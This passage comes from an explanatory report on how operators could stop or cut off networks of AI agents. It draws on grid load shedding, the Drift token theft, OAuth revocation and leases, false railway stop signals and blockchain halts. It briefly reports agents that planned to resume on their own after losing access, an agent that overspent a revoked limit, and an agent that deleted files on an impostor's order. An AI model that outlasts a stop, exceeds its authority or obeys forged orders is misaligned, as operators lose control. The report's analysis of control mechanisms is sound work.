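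The companies also had trouble learning what their automatic load shedding had done. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission company, found that shedding on its own network had worked correctly, but it lacked the information to assess shedding on local networks. Operators of agents would face the same problem if each triggered its own stop separately.

### What could every operator of agents measure?

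Agents have no equivalent of frequency. Their operators can measure many things about their own agents, but each measure leaves out something important, and somebody else can usually influence it:

| Signal | Who could distort it | Harm it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of requests that fail | The service that answers them, or anyone able to overload it | Theft with valid credentials, where most requests succeed |
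| Spending | Trading partners, or the agents themselves | An intrusion in which no money changes hands |
| Number of messages | Anyone who can send messages to the agents | A few harmful instructions among ordinary traffic |

These signals also look different to different operators. Suppose 100 companies each run an agent that spends $10,000 an hour, and one small supplier normally receives $10,000 an hour in total. A fault makes every agent order an extra $1,000 of goods an hour from that supplier. Each buyer sees its spending rise by 10%, which may look like a busy hour, while the supplier sees its orders rise elevenfold. A local trigger would probably fire only at the supplier, which can refuse orders but can't switch off the buyers' agents.

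The buyers could pool their figures, but then they would depend on messages again. A dishonest operator could report a false figure, and whoever added up the total would become a single point of failure, like the company that calculates the S&P 500. Grid frequency is harder to manipulate, because changing it across a continental grid takes a very large amount of real power.

The closest match to grid frequency is probably the condition of a service that many agents share. If a model provider or marketplace is overloaded, all of its users get slow replies, and each can reduce its own demand without consulting the others. Computers on the internet already send data more slowly when some of it goes missing, because that usually means a link is overloaded. Operators could use the same approach for runaway agents that flood a service.

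A partial stop also suits overload because it matters little whose demand falls. A megawatt saved anywhere in an isolated section of the grid helps to balance that section, so relays can cut off customers who did nothing to cause the shortage. If a few agents are breaking into a company, however, pausing a random tenth of all agents would stop only about a tenth of the intruders on average, so that case calls for a stop aimed at the agents responsible.

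### Local stops for agents

A local trigger for agents should not let one operator's pause push the others toward pausing, a requirement that the voltage protection failed to meet in 2025. A trigger based on failed requests risks this. If operator A pauses its agents, B's agents stop getting replies from them, and B's failure rate rises. B then pauses too, which raises C's failure rate. Paused agents could avoid this by answering "paused" instead of staying silent, with every operator leaving those answers out of its failure rate.

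Operators of agent networks would also need more than one trigger, just as a grid needs protection against high voltage as well as low frequency. Some emergencies call for an action other than a stop. EPRI says that disconnecting either customers or power stations tends to worsen high voltage, so the grid needs equipment that absorbs reactive power. Similarly, pausing the agents that block attacks on a company could leave it exposed.

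When overloaded, a marketplace could follow the order of the grid's stages. It might first pause optional work, such as market research, then agents whose operators had accepted interruptions in return for lower fees, then ordinary trade. Agents whose sudden halt could endanger people would come last. Every operator has a reason to claim this protection for its agents, so somebody else has to approve the list, as regulators do for electricity. Protected agents should be exempt only from the automatic stages. Their operators must still be able to stop them, because a protected agent may well be the one that is misbehaving, whereas a hospital is unlikely to cause a national power shortage.

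Agents should not restart automatically. In July 2026, one of the agents that lost access to Hugging Face planned to continue once the service recovered, much as the wind turbines reconnected in 2006. Even harmless agents may return with a backlog of work and overload the service again. The marketplace could readmit them in small groups, with one party in charge, and wait after each group to see whether the original problem returns.

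## Revoking access after the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

The services that an agent uses can also stop it by refusing its requests. In August 2025, several companies did this to Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites, after intruders stole the credentials it used to reach customers' data. Drift belonged to Salesloft, a maker of sales software. Drift itself had not misbehaved, but a harmful agent with the same access would have been just as hard to cut off.

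### How the breach unfolded

Drift turned conversations with website visitors into sales leads and recorded them in Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To connect to Salesforce, it held access tokens, strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. According to security notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, intruders had access to Salesloft's software code between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens.

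In the Google advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the intruders copied data out of Salesforce from August 8 until at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Google's figure includes organizations that may not have had data stolen.

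On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybercrime news site, points out that Salesloft's notice that day did not mention stolen tokens. In the notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce and said the issue did not affect customers without that connection.

Both pieces of advice were unsafe. The intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Reconnecting was risky because it gave Drift new tokens to store before anyone had secured its systems. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, dates the whole intrusion from March 22 to September 5. Salesloft saw no sign of continuing theft, but it invited customers to reconnect before it knew how the intruders got in. OpenAI made a similar mistake when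 it restarted its tests in July 2026.

Google confirmed the email theft on August 28 and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the intruders had taken tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Salesforce and Google then cut off more of Drift's connections, and Salesloft eventually took the whole product offline.

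### Who could cut off what

No company could revoke everything the intruders had taken:

| Who acted | What they cut off | Date | Days since August 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's tokens for Salesforce | August 20 | 12 |
| Salesforce | Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot | August 27 or 28 | 19 or 20 |
| Google | Drift's email tokens and its link to Google Workspace | August 28 | 20 |
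| Salesforce | All other Salesloft products | August 28 | 20 |
| Salesloft | Drift itself | September 5 | 28 |
| Each customer | Keys it had given Drift for other services | From late August | Varied |

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give August 27 as the date Salesforce cut off Drift, and Krebs on Security gives August 28. The last row covers customers who had connected Drift to another service by copying in that service's key. Salesloft could not cancel those keys, so each customer had to cancel them at each service.

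Most of the delay came from finding out what the intruders had stolen. Revoking the Salesforce tokens took no more than a day once Salesloft detected the problem, but by then the theft had been going on for almost two weeks. The email tokens remained valid for another eight days because nobody had realized they had been stolen too.

Cloudflare (2025), a company that protects and speeds up websites, published a detailed timeline of its losses. The intruders entered its Salesforce records on August 12, and on August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare did not hear about the breach until August 23. Workday, another customer, learned of it the same day and itself disconnected Drift.

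The stolen text contained 104 keys to Cloudflare's services, which could have let the intruders into its customers' accounts. Revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel these keys, so Cloudflare replaced all of them between August 26 and 29. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesforce's cut-off of all Salesloft products was the least targeted of these stops. *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), Salesloft's log of the outage, shows that the company began investigating reports of lost connections at 3:59 p.m. Eastern time on August 28 and first attributed them to Salesforce's decision at 6:42 p.m., so the staff who kept the log may not have known about the stop in advance. Mandiant found no evidence that the intruders had done more than limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main product, so the stop was broader than necessary, though Salesforce could not have known that at the time.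 Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reported that Salesforce restored the other products on September 7, after ten days, but kept Drift disabled.

During the outage, Salesloft's other AI agents kept running on the customer data they had last received. Cutting a link can therefore leave an agent working from increasingly outdated information. Salesloft's records also diverged from Salesforce's, and staff had to reconcile them before each customer could resume the connection.

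### Why a revoked token may still work

Drift used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends an *access token* with each request. When that token expires, the program uses a *refresh token* to get another. The intruders had stolen both kinds, so they could continue after an access token expired.

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for cancelling tokens, describes two common designs. In one, the token is only a reference number, and the service asks the issuer about it at every request, so the next request fails once the issuer has revoked the token. In the other, the token contains the permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's signature, so the service can check it without contacting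 the issuer.

A self-contained token saves time, but its signature shows only that the issuer once granted the permission, not that the permission still stands (API Evangelist, 2026). If an issuer creates a one-hour token at 2:00 and revokes it at 2:10, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until 3:00. The same happens if the issuer revokes only the refresh token. The OAuth standard requires issuers that offer revocation to support it for refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens.

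A token may still work after the issuer answers a revocation request with a success code. The change may reach some of the issuer's servers later than others. The issuer also sends the same code when it does not recognize the token, so an operator who submits the wrong one sees no error. It is safer to test afterward that each service refuses the token.

The agent may also be relying on an old check of its own authority, like the buying agent that spent up to its former $20,000 limit. Server maintenance had stretched that negotiation over several days, so the agent's only check was days old when it closed the deal. Reid and colleagues suggest that it should have confirmed its authority just before committing. It would be safer still if the marketplace checked the agent's authority, because the limit would then hold even if the agent skipped its own check.

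### Lists of revoked tokens

A service that accepts self-contained tokens can download a list of revoked ones from the issuer. If it does so every hour, a token revoked just after a download will keep working for almost another hour. More frequent downloads shorten this delay but create more traffic. The issuer can remove a token from the list once it has expired, so shorter token lifetimes keep the list short.

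Checking every request with the issuer removes most of the delay, but no agent can act while the issuer is unreachable.

### Revocation signals between companies

The issuer can notify services when something changes instead of waiting for them to ask. The Shared Signals Framework standardizes how one company sends signed security messages to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of those messages. API Evangelist dates the final approval of both standards to September 2, 2025, five days after Salesforce cut off Salesloft. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes them, calls them the first global standards for sharing security events in real time.

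*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users" and includes messages for a revoked session, a changed credential and a new risk level. Another message reports a change to a detail inside a token. If the buying agent's spending limit had been in its token, such a message could have notified the marketplace of the cut to $10,000.

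In the Drift breach, Salesloft could have used signals to warn every connected service at once, and each service could have cut Drift off without waiting for its customers to act. But on August 20 Salesloft thought only the Salesforce connection was affected, so it would probably have warned only Salesforce. Signals would have saved time mainly after August 28, when the wider theft was known.

Microsoft already uses this approach between Entra, its sign-in service, and products such as Exchange and Teams. It aims for a nearly immediate response when an administrator disables an account, but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Narrowing an account's rights by changing its group membership can take up to a day. The system does not support guest accounts, which companies use to admit people from outside, so its fast revocation does not cover the access between organizations that matters most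 in an agent network.

Two companies that follow the same standard may still be unable to exchange a particular message. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft of minimum requirements, says each system must support at least one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that break security rules. One company could therefore send only notices of revoked sessions while another accepted only notices of changed credentials, and both would comply. None of the three uses covers a changed spending limit.

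The draft also lets receivers accept messages as they are sent or collect them periodically, though periodic collection brings back some of the delay of a downloaded list. The draft is not yet final. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that the working group agreed on September 15 to revise it and restart the reviews, which take 75 days in total.

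### Leases and heartbeats

With a lease, the issuer only has to decline the next renewal, so nobody has to reach the agent or tell each service about the stop. Each renewal request also works as a heartbeat, a regular message that shows the sender is still running. The longest that an agent can keep acting after a stop is:

longest activity = remaining lifetime + clock error

Suppose an agent gets a five-minute lease at 12:00:00 and the issuer decides to stop the agent at 12:01:00. If the clock at the service that checks the lease is two seconds slow, the service will accept the agent's requests until 12:05:02, which is 4 minutes and 2 seconds after the decision. The delay is longest when the issuer decides immediately after a renewal, because the lease then has its full five minutes left.

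Shorter leases stop agents sooner but require more renewals. For one million agents that renew just before their leases expire, with the same clock error, the trade-off is:

| Lease | Longest activity after a stop | Renewals per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 32 seconds | 33,333 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 2 seconds | 3,333 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 2 seconds | 278 |
| 28 hours | 28 hours 2 seconds | 10 |

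If the issuer fails and stays down, agents on five-minute leases stop at a rate of about 3,333 a second until all one million have stopped. If they instead renew halfway through each lease, the load doubles to about 6,667 renewals a second, but an outage of less than two and a half minutes stops none of them. After a longer outage, all the agents will request new leases at once, and an issuer that can handle only 3,333 requests a second will need five minutes to readmit them.

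Splitting the agents among ten issuers would limit the damage from any one failure to 100,000 agents. But an order to shut down the whole network would then have to reach all ten issuers, and any issuer that missed it would keep renewing its agents' leases.

Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now gives apps that can receive revocation signals tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. Microsoft explains in its guidance on resilience that these apps then need to contact the sign-in service less often. But if a signal goes missing, the old token may keep working for more than a day.

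The bulk copying of Cloudflare's support cases took less than five minutes, so even a five-minute lease could have expired too late to stop it. A short lease also stops a thief only after the issuer knows to refuse renewal. Until August 20, anyone with a stolen refresh token could have kept getting new access tokens, however short their lifetime. Limiting how much data one token can retrieve would have addressed the copying more directly.

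Revoking access abruptly can also interrupt legitimate work. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, the manual for a product that manages employees' accounts, warns that long-running operations fail if a revocation signal disables the software account they are using. An agent that lost its account this way could leave a job half finished.

### When the check gets no answer

A service that cannot check whether a permission is still valid must either accept the request (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

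Web browsers have usually failed open. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a statement signed by a company that browsers trust. If someone steals the website's private key, that company can revoke the certificate, and a browser can check whether it has done so. But many browsers have loaded the site even when they got no response, because otherwise an outage at one certificate company would have blocked every site that relied on it. An attacker who has the stolen key and controls the user's connection can therefore impersonate the site and block the check. Failing closed would prevent this impersonation, but anyone able to overload the certificate company could then make all of those sites unreachable.

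Agent networks face the same choice. A lease fails closed, while a system that relies only on revocation signals fails open, because the receiver can't tell a broken connection from a day with nothing to revoke. Tulshibagwale and colleagues partly address this by requiring senders to send a test message on request. A receiver that requested one every minute would soon notice a broken channel, but it would still have to decide how to respond.

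The sensible choice depends on the action the agent requests. A marketplace that loses contact with the issuer might let agents read public prices for another hour but refuse payments immediately. A price check that goes wrong does little harm, but a payment to another company may be impossible to reverse.

In a system that uses both signals and one-hour leases, a signal would normally stop an agent within minutes, and if the signal got lost, the lease would still end the agent's access within about an hour. *Securing the MCP, Part Two* (Graham, 2026) describes such a design, built on IBM's sign-in software. For each action, the agent's tool server obtains a five-minute database credential, and Shared Signals carries revocations to the connected apps.

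### Agent identities and manual kill switches

An organization has to identify the access it wants to revoke. Many agents act through an employee's account, and closing that account also locks out the employee and may leave the agent's other accounts open. An agent with its own identity is easier to stop without locking out an employee, as long as other companies recognize that identity.

Standards for this are at an early stage. *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) proposes standard identity details for agents that a sign-in service could pass to other companies. It is one person's draft and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft was due to expire on September 27, 2026, unless renewed.

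Another draft, the IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), concerns apps that let people sign in through their employer but then issue their own tokens. Those tokens may keep working after the employer closes an employee's account. Under the 2013 standard, the employer can't ask the app to revoke them, because the app accepts such requests only from the program that received the token. The draft defines a separate revocation request for this case.

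Current products still depend heavily on people. Okta, which sells sign-in software, describes a "kill switch" for AI agents that an administrator must operate by hand. The administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. Existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it advises customers to set up alerts and write a procedure for responding to them.

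Suppose an administrator takes 20 minutes to respond to an alert and disables all three, but does not revoke the existing tokens. If the agent renewed a one-hour token just before the administrator finished, it could keep working until 80 minutes after the alert. It could also keep using any keys that other companies had issued to it directly. Its operator would have to cancel those one service at a time, as Drift's customers did.

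## False stop signals on railways

Polish trains carry radios that stop the train when they receive an emergency signal called radio-stop. In August 2023, unauthorized people sent this signal and stopped trains in several parts of the country. Unlike the intruders who abused Drift, they did not have to steal credentials, because the radios did not check who was sending the signal.

### Poland, August 2023

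Radio-stop is meant to halt trains before they reach a danger. It runs on an old analog radio network that Poland's rail companies share. Nothing in the signal proves who sent it, so the receivers treated every alarm as genuine.

False signals stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, on the night of Friday, August 25. The trains stopped at about 11:30 p.m., and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m. (CFTS, *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*). Some of the signals came with the Russian national anthem, which raised suspicions of sabotage, and freight traffic was paused as a precaution (*Polish rail signalling malfunction could be linked to Russian sabotage*). More false signals followed on Sunday on the line from Warsaw to Białystok. Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported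 that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend.

That Sunday, the authorities in Białystok arrested two men, aged 29 and 24. The older was a serving police officer. His force dismissed him, and a court ordered both men held for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). On Tuesday, false signals in four regions stopped another 25 trains, delaying them by an average of seven minutes (TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*). Somebody else must have sent these signals, since the two men were already under arrest.

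PKP PLK, the company that runs the national rail network, said that passengers had been in no danger and noted that radio-stop is separate from the equipment that controls traffic (quoted in *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*). In a later case, Poland's internal security agency caught a 57-year-old man in Wrocław in April 2025 who had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. The agency said that he had risked a large-scale disaster (ABW, 2025). The company and the agency may both be right, because a needless stop on open track is much less dangerous than one on a bridge.

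Rail companies already knew about the problem. The state auditor, NIK, found that one regional operator had listed unauthorized radio-stop signals in its risk registers from 2020 to 2023. But replacing the radios was expensive, and every company that ran trains had to take part. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* puts the cost at about 200 million zloty, most of which the train companies would pay. After the August incidents, PKP PLK decided to speed up the work.

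Poland is still far from replacing the old system. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that the system could be switched off completely only once a digital radio network called GSM-R was running, and it could not give a date (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The current project covers about 13,800 km of line, and PKP PLK announced in *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) that the network would reach about 1,500 km in early 2026. PKP PLK expects GSM-R to greatly reduce the risk of false alarms, but a train that still obeys the old signal remains exposed, however secure the new one is.

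### The brake link on American trains

A similar weakness affects American freight trains. A device at the rear of the train reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory first published in July 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the link's authentication as weak. The device therefore cannot reliably verify that a command comes from its own locomotive. An attacker could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the protocol. CISA knew of no attack that had used it.

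The rail industry had known about the weakness for 20 years. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, someone reported it to the Association of American Railroads (AAR) in 2005, and the researcher Neil Smith found it again in 2012. Smith says that the AAR, which maintains the protocol, wanted real-world proof and would not accept a laboratory test. Getting such proof would have been dangerous. According to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, the AAR's head of security argued in 2016 that no "cyber-driven derailment" had ever happened outside testing. In posts on X quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Smith wrote that the AAR later dismissed the flaw because the devices were at the "end of life", although railroads still use them.

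The AAR did not mention the flaw in its public reply to the advisory, which Luczak prints in full in *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*. It said next-generation devices could improve communication and "securely enhance reliability", and that it had recently supported a government project to find vulnerabilities in equipment.

Smith and CISA disagree about how bad an attack could be. Smith believes someone could shut down the entire national railway. CISA's acting cybersecurity chief told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to the tracks, specialized equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes a widespread attack unlikely without many people around the country. The Polish cases involved a different system, but they suggest that local disruption doesn't take a large organization, since the man in Wrocław kept it up for more than a year.

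Because the flaw is in a shared protocol, no manufacturer can fix it alone, and Siemens plans no software update for its devices. Ondas' *Association of American Railroads selects dot16 protocol* (2025) estimates that about 70,000 devices need upgrading. Ondas led the development of the replacement standard, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Smith expects the work to take more than five years and cost over $7 billion. That is about $100,000 per device, so his figure may include much more than the cost of equipment.

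The same link can also fail to deliver a genuine brake command. In May 2026 a congressman proposed that an advisory committee consider whether repeating the command until the rear device receives it would improve safety (Nehls (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas*). The committee would also consider more frequent checks of the connection. The designers of the new devices therefore have to block false commands without losing more real ones.

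### Why so many people may stop a train

Railways have long allowed many people to order a stop. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction could give a danger signal. They had to carry detonators on duty, small charges that exploded under a passing train to warn its driver. The driver then had to stop before proceeding cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal too, so a breakdown in communication also led to a stop.

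Open access made sense because the person who first sees a danger is often not the person in charge. If a train stalled, its rear guard might be the only one who knew that another train could run into it. The rules sent him back along the line at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if he reached one sooner, to protect his train. There may not be time to ask for permission, since a modern train traveling at 100 km/h covers more than 800 meters in 30 seconds. A needless stop usually causes a delay of only a few minutes.

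With the old method, a prankster had to stand on the track to place a detonator, which was risky and affected only the trains on that line. Radio lets one hidden sender stop many trains at once. Stop orders to AI agents have even fewer physical limits, because they can be sent from anywhere in the world.

Railways responded to common misuse of passenger alarms by limiting what the alarm does while keeping it available to everyone. One British operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. In 1933 the label on the handle told passengers that pulling it would stop the train. On current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes only if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

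This change makes false alarms less disruptive and helps in a real emergency if the train is in a tunnel. But passengers who pull the alarm may see nothing happen. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. In 2023, around 100 passengers left a train at Clapham Common in a similar way. If a stop order is only a request, the recipient has to acknowledge it at once. Otherwise, an operator that gets no answer from another company's agents may turn to a more drastic stop, such as cutting off the whole company.

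### Protecting a stop order

Digital signatures add almost no delay, because software can check one in less than a millisecond. Giving a signing key to everyone who might need one is harder, and a track worker without a key could not stop a train. Someone who steals a key can order stops until every recipient knows that the key is no longer valid, and the Drift breach showed how long that can take. An owner who loses a key cannot send real stop orders, so each operator should keep a spare in a separate place.

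Signatures do not prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order and sends it again later. One defence is to time-stamp each order. Recipients might reject any order more than 30 seconds old, which adds no delay, but a recipient whose clock is a minute fast will then reject genuine orders. The other defence is for each sender to number its orders and for recipients to ignore any number that is not higher than the last. Neither defence helps against a stolen key, since the thief can sign new orders. If orders are numbered, the thief could also send one with a very high number, and recipients would then ignore the real owner's lower-numbered orders. When an owner replaces a lost key, the new key needs its own count, or recipients may mistake its first orders for old ones.

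Requiring several signers, as the stop certificates described earlier do, protects against a single stolen key. But a stop order then has to wait for the slowest signer it needs, which may take minutes if the signers are people. Lost keys can also block it. If five of seven operators must sign, three lost keys make a stop impossible.

With limited scope, each key can stop only certain things, such as payments on one marketplace. This adds no delay as long as the sender knows where the danger is. A thief can do less damage with such a key, but if its owner loses it, nobody else may be able to stop that marketplace. The limits also have to fit the danger. Pawlik (2018), in *Wyzwania migracji do GSM-R*, a presentation on Poland's move to digital radio, notes that the emergency call covers fixed network cells and does not move with the train. Similarly, a harmful agent could escape a stop on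 one marketplace by moving to another. Scope should also limit what type of action a key can order. The agent that deleted its files on an impostor's order would have been protected if stop orders could only pause it.

With automatic expiry, a false stop ends even if nobody lifts it. The stop takes effect as quickly as any other, but a justified one may end too early if the sender has lost its key or its connection and cannot renew the order. Activity then resumes because no signal arrives, which is the opposite of the 1898 rule. It would be safer for dangerous activities to wait for a person's approval when the order expires, though false stops would then last longer. A thief can keep renewing a stop, but every renewal gives investigators another chance to trace it.

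A rate limit might allow each operator two immediate stops a day and require a second signature for any more. A third stop would then have to wait for the other signer, even in a real emergency. The limit would also restrict anyone who stole an operator's key, though the thief could use up both stops and leave the operator unable to act alone. Replacing a lost key should not give the operator two more immediate stops, because a dishonest operator could then evade the limit by repeatedly reporting its keys lost.

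Railways have traditionally used penalties to deter misuse, and penalties add no delay. The 1933 alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty, and misuse is still an offence in Britain. According to Ground News' *The Trial over Illegal Train Stops Has Concluded*, two men tried in Poland for sending radio-stop signals, one of them a police officer, faced 3.5 and 1.5 years in prison. But penalties deter only people who expect to be caught. Signatures help by showing whose key signed an order, though a stolen key points to the wrong person. An operator that promptly reports a lost or stolen key should therefore not be liable for its later use. Penalties can also discourage honest people from stopping something dangerous. The British offence avoids this by covering only those who act "without reasonable cause".

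### How sure should the recipient be?

A valid signature does not prove that there is an emergency, so the recipient may still have to decide whether to obey. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a false stop, and L the extra loss if a needed stop does not happen. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is therefore cheaper when:

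p > C / (C + L)

If C is $1 million and L is $50 million, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The recipient should stop even if 49 out of 50 such orders are false. The rule also supports the railways' choice of open access, since a missed stop may kill people, while a false one delays trains by minutes.

An attacker can exploit such a low threshold. Suppose a network receives one genuine stop order a year and an attacker adds 40 false ones that look the same. Each order then has a 1 in 41 chance of being genuine, or 2.4%. Under the rule, the operators should obey all of them, and the false stops cost $40 million. If the attacker sends 60 false orders instead, the chance falls to 1.6%. The operators should then ignore every order, including the genuine one, and the missed stop costs them $50 million. The attacker can therefore cause a denial of service either by repeatedly interrupting the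 network or by making its emergency stop useless.

Authentication helps by removing many of the false orders, which makes each remaining one more credible. The operators can also lower C by making the first stop short and narrow. Suppose that they first pause only payments, for 15 minutes, and that this costs $20,000 if the alarm is false. Meanwhile, staff check the danger and either lift the pause or order a full stop. If the check is always right, and the pause prevents 80% of the loss in a real emergency, the cheapest response is:

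| Chance that the danger is real | Cheapest response |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.05% | Carry on |
| 0.05% to 9% | Pause payments and check |
| Above 9% | Full stop at once |

In the year with 40 false orders, the operators now pause for every order. The false alarms cost $0.8 million and the real emergency costs $10 million, so the total falls from $40 million to $10.8 million. The attacker would have to send more than 2,000 false orders a year before it became cheaper to ignore every order.

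Polish railways adopted a similar check. PKP PLK's head said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that after an alarm, the dispatcher and the driver immediately determine whether it came from that area. If it did not, the trains continue within minutes.

The rule depends on accurate estimates of C and L. If each false stop also had a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident, as might happen on a bridge, C would rise to $1.5 million and the threshold to 2.9%. The two costs may also fall on different companies. A company under attack bears most of L, while every company whose agents stop bears part of C, so the victim has a reason to order a stop on weaker evidence than the others would accept.

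A network could therefore let any one operator order a short pause but require three signatures to extend it. Whoever sees the danger first could then act at once, as railway staff could in 1898. A thief with one key could interrupt payments for only 15 minutes at a time, and the rate limit above would allow this at most twice a day.

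## Halting and reversing blockchains

An unwarranted pause on payments can expire, but if a thief has taken real money, somebody has to decide whether to take it back. Blockchain operators have faced this decision repeatedly. A blockchain is a shared ledger that records who owns which tokens. Independent operators, called validators, each keep a copy and must agree on every update. Users submit transactions, which the validators check and add to the ledger in batches called blocks. The ledger can also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold tokens and pay them out under fixed rules. Usually no single validator can stop the network, so after a theft several organizations have to stop it together. They then choose between freezing the stolen tokens and rolling back the whole ledger.

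### Ethereum, 2016: a reversal that split the network

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. bad.technology's *The DAO Hack* reports that the fund raised 14% of all ether, Ethereum's token, worth about $150 million, from 11,000 investors. On June 17, 2016, a thief took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million. The contract paid out withdrawals before updating the balance, so the thief could withdraw the same money repeatedly.

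Nobody halted Ethereum after the theft. The stolen ether was still in a smart contract on the network, which left time to argue about what to do. A group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood used that time to take back what they could, according to Fortune (2016). Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, in *To fork or not to fork*, that no single body, including the foundation, could decide whether to reverse the theft. The foundation turned to the community instead.

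The reversal came on July 20, 33 days after the theft. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) explains that at block 1,920,000, new software moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which The DAO's investors could withdraw it. This was more than was stolen because it included ether that the friendly hackers had rescued. The software moved the disputed ether without its holders' signatures but left everyone else's transactions since June 17 in place, so the reversal was much narrower than a full rollback, which is what Fortune called it.

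About 85% of miners, who then did the job of validators, switched to the new software. Some of the others kept the old ledger going, and it survives as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split owned tokens on both ledgers, but the theft was reversed only on the new one. Users also had to guard against replay, since someone could copy a payment signed for one ledger onto the other. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the foundation's resources to the new ledger but did not object to others running the old one.

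Reversing the DAO theft returned investors' money but left Ethereum's users with a divided network. A marketplace for AI agents could split in the same way if it reversed a set of trades and some operators kept using the original records.

### BNB Chain and Sui: freezing the thief's accounts

BNB Chain, a network closely linked to the Binance exchange, lost 2 million BNB tokens in October 2022. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* puts their value at about $560 million. The thief took them from a bridge, a service that moves value between blockchains by locking tokens on one and issuing matching tokens on the other. A bug let the thief forge the proofs the bridge relied on.

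The halt depended on BNB Chain's staff reaching validators "one by one" (BNB Chain, 2022). There were only 26 active validators, but they were in different time zones, which BNB Chain admits delayed the halt. Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a 'Decentralized' Blockchain Like Binance* reports that 19 of the 26 took part and that the loss was about $100 million. Cryptonewz's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022) reports that the network was running again by about 06:40 UTC on October 7, with an update that froze the thief's accounts. That was less than nine hours after the theft, based on The Block's timing.

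The validators did not reverse any transactions. BNB Chain planned votes on whether to keep the stolen tokens frozen and whether to cover the missing ones through Auto-Burn, its program for destroying BNB to reduce the supply. The second proposal would in effect have spread the loss across all BNB holders.

On May 22, 2025, a thief drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators kept the network running for other users but ignored all transactions from the thief's addresses, according to a Sui Foundation statement in *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025). About $61 million had already crossed a bridge to Ethereum, but the freeze trapped the other $162 million, as reported in CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. This narrower kind of stop works only if validators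 can identify the thief's addresses before the money moves on.

The validators froze the money without a formal vote but held one before returning it. According to the Sui Foundation, each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, which included tokens committed by its backers. The foundation excluded its own stake to remain neutral. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed after two days instead of the planned seven.

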